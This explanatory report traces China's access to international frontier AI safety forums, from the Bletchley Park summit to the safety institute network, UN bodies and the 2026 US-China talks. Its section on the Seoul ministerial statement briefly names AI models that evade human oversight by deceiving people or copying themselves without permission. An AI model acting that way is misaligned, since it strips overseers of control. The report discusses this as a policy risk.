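# China's access to forums on frontier AI safety after the AI summits turned to other subjects

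## What the AI summits gave China, and how their subject changed

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. France followed in Paris in February 2025, and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Ministers and some heads of government attend, along with AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Every summit so far has produced at least one joint declaration, none of them legally binding.

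The Bletchley summit was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and above all about its catastrophic risks. These are risks of harm on a very large scale, for example through AI-aided weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an agreement on catastrophic risk that lacked either country would leave out major developers. Both governments attended the summit and signed its declaration.

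Later summits focused less on frontier AI safety. Much of the detailed work went on outside them, in a network of government safety institutes, a European Union code of practice, United Nations bodies, meetings of scientists and, in 2026, direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Whether Americans and Chinese now have more or less contact on catastrophic risk depends partly on how much the summits had given China.

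### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain invited China to its AI summit in September 2023. A series of security rows had already strained relations between the two countries, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, as LBC reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, pointed to China's position as one of the leading nations in AI. Many in the governing Conservative Party disagreed, and Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, in a letter to withdraw the invitation.

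*Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) describes the dispute over the invitation. Truss argued that the Chinese state treats AI as a means of control at home and a tool of national security, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed". Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who usually wanted a harder line on Beijing, agreed with Sunak. He accepted that China might look at what others were doing and then go its own way, but thought it made no sense to exclude it before talks had started.

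The timetable in effect gave something to each camp. China took a full part in the first day, 1 November. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China in the opening plenary, and the delegation asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke from the same stage. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. That day's round tables covered misuse of frontier AI in biology and cyberattacks, sudden leaps in capability, and loss of human control.

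For the second day, the UK government's programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), planned two parallel meetings. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, agreed next steps with her foreign counterparts. Wu did not appear at the public events or in the group photograph. Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) that his ministry then announced he had attended a ministerial meeting that day. A British spokesperson would not comment. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them.

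It is still not quite clear which meetings Wu attended. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places him at the closed-door meetings of government leaders. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research centre, China was invited only to the ministerial meeting. The CSIS account fits the documents better, because China is not among the participants listed in the outcome statement of the leaders' session.

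That statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains the summit's most practical work. Ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies agreed to collaborate on testing new models for dangers to national security, safety and society. The governments planned to develop common testing methods, lend each other staff and share results where they could do so securely. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the plan. Given Dowden's remark, it is quite possible that nobody asked China to agree.

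China did sign the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), together with the United States, 26 other countries and the EU. About half of it concerns frontier AI. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again. All the countries present also welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Only "a number of countries", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), backed state-led testing, and China had no part in it.

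### Seoul, 2024

The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration, a ministerial statement and company commitments. The United States signed both government texts. China signed neither, though one Chinese company signed the commitments.

Leaders met online on 21 May. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, lists ten countries and the EU, the same governments that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley. In an annex, they announced their ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety, from which the network of safety institutes grew. Within six months, the governments invited to Sunak's closed session had thus become a more lasting group.

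Ministers met in person the next day, this time with China openly present. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China sent people from government, academia, civil society and leading companies, and that it engaged in the day's discussions on AI safety. The document gives neither the rank of the Chinese delegation nor a reason why China did not join the ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed. Of the twenty governments in the UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), only China's did not sign.

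China was not party to the most specific text on catastrophic risk that any of the summits has produced, which ministers agreed in Seoul. Governments at Bletchley had spoken of catastrophic harm in general terms. The Seoul ministers named two sorts of model capability that could pose "severe risks": meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and being able or tending to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

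The company commitments are separate from both government texts. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, has the full wording under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it will stay below them. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy a model at all. It was to publish all this as a safety framework before the Paris summit. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the company is to share them with trusted actors such as its home government. The commitments are voluntary.

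Sixteen companies signed at first, and the only Chinese one was Zhipu.ai, a developer of large language models, which was not on the British list of summit participants. Tencent took part in the summit but did not sign. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three.

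None of the three had published its framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. France's Mistral AI, the American firm Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published theirs either. Nvidia, which joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI, was on METR's earlier list of firms without a framework but had published one by then.

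The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the Seoul commitments and a set of AI safety commitments made inside China were strongly similar, even in their wording. Both include promises to test models for severe threats by deliberately attacking them, to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. Chinese companies therefore did not reject the content, but they seem to have been more willing to make these promises at home than on a list kept by the British government.

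### Paris and New Delhi

France called its summit the AI Action Summit, and French officials had told CSIS months beforehand that safety would be only one of five topics. China raised the level of its delegation by sending Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi Jinping's special representative. The United States sent Vice President JD Vance, who told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety.

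China signed the closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement's priorities include wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, labour markets and environmental sustainability. On safety, the signatories mainly referred to earlier work, praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits and mentioning the voluntary commitments made there. They did not adopt thresholds of the kind ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss.

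The United States and China again endorsed the same summit text at India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026. That text, the New Delhi Declaration, came out a day late, on 21 February. The National (2026) reported endorsements from 86 countries and two international organisations, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) later put the total at more than 90. Fortune (2026) described the agreement as non-binding and the week as stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

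The declaration has seven pillars, none of which is devoted to catastrophic risk. They are "secure and trusted AI", access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, science, social empowerment, the development of human skills, and resilient and efficient systems.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### From catastrophic harm to shared benefits

The table sets the government texts side by side.

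| Text | China | United States | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Names catastrophic harm; about half the text concerns frontier AI |
| Bletchley testing plan, 2023 | Not a participant | Agreed | Tests of new models for national security and safety risks |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | Not a participant | Signed | Supports AI safety research; names no particular catastrophe |
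| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Joined the talks, did not sign | Signed | Names chemical and biological weapons and evasion of human oversight |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Refers back to earlier safety work; names no catastrophic risk |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | One pillar of seven on secure and trusted AI |

The summits' subject changed gradually, and for a while the safety work became more precise even as the agenda broadened. The Bletchley Declaration opens with the enormous opportunities of AI and mentions health, education and the UN's development goals before it discusses frontier AI. In Seoul, leaders declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be interrelated goals. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity diluted what had made the first summit unusual. But ministers in Seoul also wrote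 about weapons and loss of control in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley.

After the Seoul summit, the language about safety also became less precise. "Safety" had meant preventing very large harms. In New Delhi, governments called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). That wording makes security a condition for getting the benefits, so a government can sign it without accepting that an AI model might help somebody build a weapon. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI, so supporters and critics of the change agree that it happened.

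The Bletchley Declaration is the only summit text that both China and the United States signed and that explicitly discusses catastrophic risk. China did not sign the text with the most detail on such risk, the United States did not sign the Paris statement, and the later declaration that both signed contains little about the subject. China's absence from the detailed work began well before the agenda changed, on the second day at Bletchley, when the summit was still entirely about safety.

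### Access and engagement

The phrase "China was at the table" can describe very different situations. Here, a forum is any standing body, negotiation or meeting series in which people discuss or work on frontier AI safety. Access is what a participant can do in a forum, and it has three grades.

The lowest is to attend. China had this at the ministers' meeting in Seoul, where its officials joined the discussion and left without signing.

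The summits also gave China some power to shape the text of their declarations. The Bletchley Declaration is the best example, because Sunak wanted China's signature and China could therefore ask for changes. It is hard to tell how far China did so. The passages on helping developing countries and respecting national circumstances suit the position Wu's delegation took, but many other signatories also had reasons to want them.

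The highest grade of access is taking part in technical work, meaning running tests, comparing methods and sharing results. The testing plan of 2 November 2023 offered this to its participants, but China was not among them.

Engagement, as distinct from access, means exchange between Americans and Chinese, official or not, on catastrophic risk. Diplomats sort such exchange into tracks. Track 1 is official dialogue between governments, such as the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. In Track 1.5, or semi-official dialogue, officials meet experts who attend in a private capacity. Track 2 is unofficial dialogue, with no officials present. China can have good access to a forum where no engagement takes place because the Americans have stayed away or the agenda is about something else, and both were nearly true of the Paris summit.

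Four questions help to judge how much engagement a forum produces:

1. Are both countries present?
2. Is catastrophic risk on the agenda?
3. Is technical knowledge exchanged?
4. Does a commitment or a working procedure follow?

Presence and agenda are easy to check from attendance lists and programmes. Technical exchange is harder to check, because experts can learn a good deal from each other in private conversations that leave no record. Technical knowledge here means knowledge that someone who tests or builds models could use, such as a way of measuring whether a model can help with a pathogen, and not a general statement of concern. In judging follow-up, a promise that specifies who will do what by when counts for more than a resolution to continue the conversation.

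China attended the Bletchley summit, which focused on frontier AI safety. For technical exchange, the summit offered only round tables, where participants debated risks and policies. The follow-up that included China was a scientific report and a plan to meet again. Both countries attended the New Delhi summit, but it offered little else relevant to China's access to talks on frontier AI safety, and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in its declaration.

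The Seoul company commitments deal directly with catastrophic risk, and American and Chinese firms made the same voluntary promises with the same deadline. But OpenAI and Zhipu could each keep every one of those promises without ever speaking to the other.

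## Four answers: narrowed, widened, made little difference, or rightly kept apart

Officials and researchers disagree about what happened to engagement between Americans and Chinese after the detailed work moved out of the summits. Some think it narrowed, because governments now work out how to test models in a group China does not belong to. Others think it widened, because far more officials and scientists take part than one yearly summit could hold. A third group thinks the forums made little difference, because the two governments talk when events and their relations push them to. Some Americans accept that technical engagement is limited and think it should stay that way.

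Few of these people set out to answer this exact question. Most were writing about a single forum or round of talks, so their positions on the overall shift are partly inferred from what they said about one part of it.

### The older argument about including China

Much of the disagreement goes back to the dispute over Sunak's invitation to China in 2023. A City AM opinion article from that year, *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, argues for including China, partly because AI developers were using their chips about 2.5 times more efficiently each year. At that pace, a model that needs 1,000 of the best chips would need 400 a year later, 160 after two years and 64 after three. The article argues that American limits on chip exports could therefore delay a dangerous model in China but not prevent one, and that Britain would do better to seek China's agreement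 on safety.

Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, looked instead at how the Chinese state had behaved in earlier emergencies. The state had suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19, covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for four months, and withheld reports of HIV-contaminated blood transfusions for years. A government with that record might adopt AI regulation in form but not in substance. These examples became more relevant in September 2026, when Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, because its usefulness depends on how candidly each government reports them.

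China's public statements are evidence on the other side. MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published a collection of them, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, in 2026. In 2023, for example, the Chinese foreign ministry supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 it called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Statements like these show that China is willing to talk, but they cannot show what it would do once a commitment went against its interests, which is why there are doubts about its honesty.

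The Diplomat (2024) published a more practical proposal in February of that year. It listed open questions, such as which safety standards should be international, how to govern frontier models that anyone can download, and when developers should slow down or pause. It called for governments to seek consensus on joint action simultaneously at the coming summits, at the UN and in the planned US–China talks. Two and a half years later, the debate is largely about whether these forums are parts of one effort, as the proposal treated them.

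### Engagement narrowed

Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended side events there in February 2025, contains the most precise version of the complaint that engagement narrowed. To the Chinese delegation, the network of safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, looked like a further step in a long US effort to isolate China in AI governance. In the delegation's view, the network's Western members were standardising their tests and thereby establishing "a de facto regulatory framework that excludes China".

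A testing network could amount to regulation if its methods become standards. Its members compare ways of finding out whether a model can, for instance, help with a cyberattack. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, expected this to lead to shared procedures, which would make it easier for a company to deal with testers in several countries and could later feed into formal standards. A Chinese developer would then encounter those standards only after others had decided what to test for and which results count as dangerous. The Geopolitechs account ends with the worry that China might respond by building its own standards, splitting AI governance into blocs as happened with internet governance.

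Chinese officials have complained about exclusive groups for years. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that his country opposed "creating small circles targeting certain countries" (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*). Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, said that AI governance must not become the "exclusive purview of wealthy nations" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*), and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said much the same in June 2026 (China Daily, 2026).

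These speeches are weaker evidence for the narrowing view than they first seem, because neither speaker asked to take part in joint tests of frontier models. Fu Cong objected mainly to barriers that keep countries from using new technology, and Ma objected mainly to how little say developing countries have.

ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes a conference in July 2024 at which Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, urged China to found an AI safety institute so that it could join the international network of such institutes. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment calls China's self-described counterpart to the institutes abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke at a side event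 in Paris that month. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) later accused "some major countries" of trying to shut down platforms for collaboration and described geopolitical interference as a safety concern in itself.

Some researchers in the West also wanted China in the network. Before its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would vote and see everything the network shared, associate members would join working groups and see selected material, and observers would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers, such as the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which had built a test that covers AI help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The projects would run for a fixed time, so any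 trouble from failed cooperation would end with the project.

CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* was more cautious about expansion in general. Because risks cross borders, there is a case for more members, but a larger group would lose some of the agility and consensus of a small one. As a compromise, newcomers might first have to show that they could contribute. On expertise alone, several Chinese bodies would probably have passed that test more easily than Australia or Kenya, two founding members that had not yet clearly said whether they would set up an institute. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) still described the network's membership as "unfortunately excluding China".

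All this assumes that China would have joined if the members had let it, but some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, Li and Li (2024), two scholars at Chinese universities, attributed their country's absence to an intention to keep its distance from Western-centred efforts to set norms, yet also insisted that China must not be excluded. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a country that stays away on purpose has not been shut out. China was not fully excluded either, since individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings.

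People who think that engagement widened can also fairly reply that the summits never gave China any technical work to lose, since it had no part even in the Bletchley testing plan. Those who think it narrowed can then argue only that China's absence from the meetings where people compare testing methods matters more each year as those methods improve and spread, even if China has lost no access it once had.

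### Engagement widened

When Ma made his complaint in September 2025, he was speaking at the launch of the UN Dialogue, an annual meeting on AI governance for governments and others. He also welcomed the Dialogue and the UN Panel, a body of 40 scientists and other experts, calling both important platforms for communication and for building consensus. China has a full seat at the Dialogue, something it never had in the inner sessions at Bletchley.

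*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) has the best material for the view that China's access widened. It describes more activity than a two-day summit could have held. All 193 UN member states could take part in the first UN Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which followed consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The UN Panel presented its first report there. At another Geneva meeting that week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank and a member of CnAISDA, invited organisations worldwide to pool their means of testing AI models. Later in July, China held the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where organisers had said to expect more than 1,400 guests and over 140 forums.

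Direct talks between the Chinese and US governments matter most for engagement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the agreement that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in May 2026 as a promise to end a two-year freeze. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises to rehearse an AI emergency. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the two countries' 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia.

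Forums that are not only for governments may even have an advantage. In the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments were the only group to put help for developing countries first. Most of the other groups, including scientists and companies, put safety first. A forum that gives these groups a larger role could keep catastrophic risk on the agenda after ministers have lost interest.

Hardly anyone explicitly concludes that access has widened, however. That view assumes that five forums produce more exchange than one, but the article that lists the most meetings has a title about a growing divide. The American speaker at the UN Dialogue, a senior adviser from the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues found the Geneva debate abstract, and doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the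 United States and China first cooperated on particular issues. The Dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session.

More forums can also mean more separation. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, have agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The United States has Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, with 24 signatories. Several participants in the same discussion feared that the two together would strengthen the division of AI governance into two camps. The view that China's access has widened would be much weaker if American and Chinese specialists were attending more meetings than before, but not with each other.

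### Forums follow events

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander date the turning point for the bilateral talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. About five weeks later, the presidents agreed to talk. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described Mythos as a sudden jump in ability and said the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors. On this account, the announcement about Mythos, rather than any forum, brought the governments together.

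Relations between Washington and Beijing are the other part of the explanation. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, followed a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco. After Trump returned to office, little came of the idea of a second round, and dealings over AI centred on chips and computing power. Even in May 2026, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) nevertheless credited the leaders' meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

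The best-known precedent is the nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire recalls that they produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later the two governments had signed an agreement on a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. McGuire led US–China AI policy on the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thinks Chinese leaders, who have never lived through such a crisis, lack the sense of responsibility it gave the other two powers.

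If forums only follow events, it matters little whether China belongs to the institute network or sits at the UN. But a startling advance can leave the governments as far apart as before. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which greatly raised the sense of competition. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) expected the shock to help sustain opposition to Chinese participation in safety work, and no official talks followed for more than a year. To bring the governments together, an advance apparently needs to look dangerous to both, not merely threatening to one. Whether they see the same danger may depend on what their experts have been telling them.

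Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that new models made talks more urgent, but he also points to Chinese investment in safety since 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his company's. Some Chinese researchers therefore already knew which risks to test for by the time of Mythos.

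Preparation also affects what happens after a shock. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before they need it. The incident channel, for example, would be hard to improvise during an emergency. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff for the purpose.

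A line for reporting incidents also helps only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri made this point in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He welcomed the channel as a first step and proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That question concerns testing, which the institutes do.

### Technical work belongs among allies

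McGuire grants that both countries want to prevent a terrorist from building a biological weapon with AI. But he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up with the United States, which he put about eight months ahead in the spring of 2026, and that it treats safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. His chief evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where American technical experts set out the main shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. Chinese actors meanwhile smuggle American chips and copy American models by "distillation", training their own models on the American models' answers. McGuire concludes that China would not accept a real constraint under these conditions, and he sees no way to verify that it was keeping one.

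He considers three options for Washington. It could loosen its export controls and hope for good faith, or wait for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. He rejects both as gambles, the first on China's goodwill and the second on disaster. That leaves "maximum pressure", which means closing every gap in the controls so that the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. A China that far behind would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its promises for fear of reprisal. Talks may continue in the meantime, provided they deal only with safety.

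McGuire writes about talks between governments, but his reasoning applies with more force to technical forums like the institute network, because testers exchange more detailed knowledge than diplomats do. Testing a model includes drawing out its full capabilities, and the same skill is useful for building a stronger one. Even Adan and colleagues, who wanted China in the network, thought institutes might wish to withhold such techniques from each other. They also thought methods for testing national security risks might best stay among countries that already share intelligence.

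Such distrust does not follow party lines. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks in May 2026, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected intellectual property theft. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to the idea, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported it.

McGuire became a little more open to dialogue once it had begun, but no more optimistic about its prospects. After the September 2026 summit, VOA reported, he told a panel that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this race complicates any cooperation, though talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He had not softened on exports. In NOTUS's *What will be the main long-term impact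 of the Trump-Xi summit?*, he predicted after the May meeting "a disastrous detente on export controls", so by his reasoning Washington has the talks without the pressure that was meant to make them work.

McGuire's account of Geneva is that of a former official whose own side took part in the meeting. The outline is not in dispute, and Singer describes the meeting in almost the same way. But according to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The mismatch may have had more to do with who led the delegation and what instructions it had than with who attended. In any case, one meeting is a small sample. McGuire's view will look weaker if Chinese delegates bring testers to the new dialogue and leave chips aside, and stronger if they complain about export controls again.

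His own evidence reveals a problem with this remedy. He writes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union. People who think this would probably become more suspicious of American proposals as the American lead grew. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, as summarised by AI Safety in China, similarly argues that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they share some guardrails.

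Much also depends on the kind of danger. The 2023 arithmetic about chips concerns a model of fixed ability, which becomes cheaper to build every year. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a pathogen, export controls only delay China, which will reach that level with or without good tests. In cyberattack and defence the stronger side wins, so a lead is useful for as long as it lasts. McGuire's case is therefore better for cyber than for pathogens, where he himself says that the long-term answer is cooperation.

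MacCarthy and Schonander reply that McGuire treats the talks as a negotiation, in which one side gives something up because the other does. They want a regular exchange between specialists in which each country describes how it finds and reduces a short list of risks, then acts for its own reasons, with no verification required. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government affirmed a restraint it already thought sensible. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field where the two would accept such an arrangement. Both views could be right, because sharing a testing method demands much less of a government than giving up a weapon.

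### Where the answers meet

The view that technical work should stay among allies is a judgement about what should happen, so people can hold it whether they think China's access narrowed, widened or changed little. It fits most easily with the view that access narrowed. A Chinese diplomat and an American hawk can agree that the institute network keeps China away from the most useful knowledge, and disagree only about whether it should.

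Their practical advice differs less than their rhetoric. Adan and colleagues thought that institutes could safely share how they are organised, which models they test and for what, the software they use, and what they count as an incident. Singer, writing about the bilateral talks a year and a half later, wants the two countries to discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave, but to withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology and the prompts that draw sensitive data out of a model. Both would share methods in outline and protect the details that could help an attacker or a competitor. Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander also agree with McGuire that chip exports should stay out of the talks. They disagree about whether China would accept such a forum, and whether participants could safely share enough to matter.

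Access could also have both narrowed and widened, if more people meet but fewer of them exchange anything a tester could use. Someone who thinks events matter more than forums may still value forums for keeping contacts and definitions ready for when leaders want them. The view that access widened is harder to reconcile with the view that events matter more, because supporters of each cite the 2026 talks as their best evidence, either as a gain from having more channels or as proof that the channels made little difference.

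### The facts in dispute

Five questions of fact divide the four answers.

1. Why is China outside the institute network? DigiChina reported three guesses in early 2025: that China was slow to found an institute, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of founding one and then receiving no invitation. The narrowing view needs the second to be at least partly true. If China stayed out by choice, the complaint about small circles loses much of its force.

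2. Do rules bind those who did not draft them? The EU's voluntary code of practice, with which providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with European law, had no Chinese drafters. If Chinese developers follow it anyway, absence costs China influence but may cost safety little. If they ignore it, those who wanted China in the room have a stronger case. Cai has said that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines, though she was speaking of American rules and not European ones.

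3. Does a UN seat count if Washington objects? CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* places the United States among the opponents of the UN Dialogue the day before its launch in September 2025. Ten months later an American adviser spoke at the first session. For the widening view it matters whether this was the start of participation or a courtesy.

4. Do scientists' texts reach governments? Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the risk categories of the international safety reports in Chinese AI law. A Chinese foreign policy institute also cited the International AI Safety Report on the eve of the May 2026 summit. Neither observation proves influence, since officials can cite a report in support of what they already meant to do. But if such texts do shape policy, meetings of scientists are a form of engagement that lists of official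 forums miss.

5. What caused the 2026 talks? Mythos came first, and the order of events favours those who think that forums follow. Yet better relations between the presidents, growing Chinese expertise and years of unofficial contact all preceded the agreement too. To separate them one would have to know who proposed the talks, when, and what had persuaded them.

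## Why China is outside the network of safety institutes

No published rule bars China from the network of safety institutes, whose founders never wrote down who could join or how. Two common explanations for China's absence are that the American officials who set up the network wanted to begin with friendly governments and that China had no single institute to send. Both were true in 2024, but the lack of an institute is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because the founders made allowances for other countries.

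### From Seoul to San Diego

The network's founding text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), is annexed to the Seoul leaders' declaration. It describes a network "among key partners" but does not define the term. The partners might share information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitor safety incidents and create tests together, and they intended to promote international standards.

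The network's membership differs slightly from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul and were at first potential members, according to CSIS, but they take part only through the EU. In September 2024, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that the last founding member would instead be Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul text.

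The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), sets out four areas of work. Members planned to share research on the risks of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, sometimes through joint exercises, and agree on how to interpret the results. The fourth, "inclusion", meant helping countries in all regions and at all levels of development to take part.

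Not all of the network's work concerned catastrophic risk. TIME reported three priorities for the San Francisco meeting: AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers build other products on) and risk assessments for advanced systems. Governments and charities announced $11 million for research, all of it on AI-generated content, including fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children.

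The word "safety" soon disappeared from the names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept many of the institute's core functions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

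The new name describes the work fairly well. Members have published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, which are tests run and scored largely by software. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, introduced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States remained involved after the change of president.

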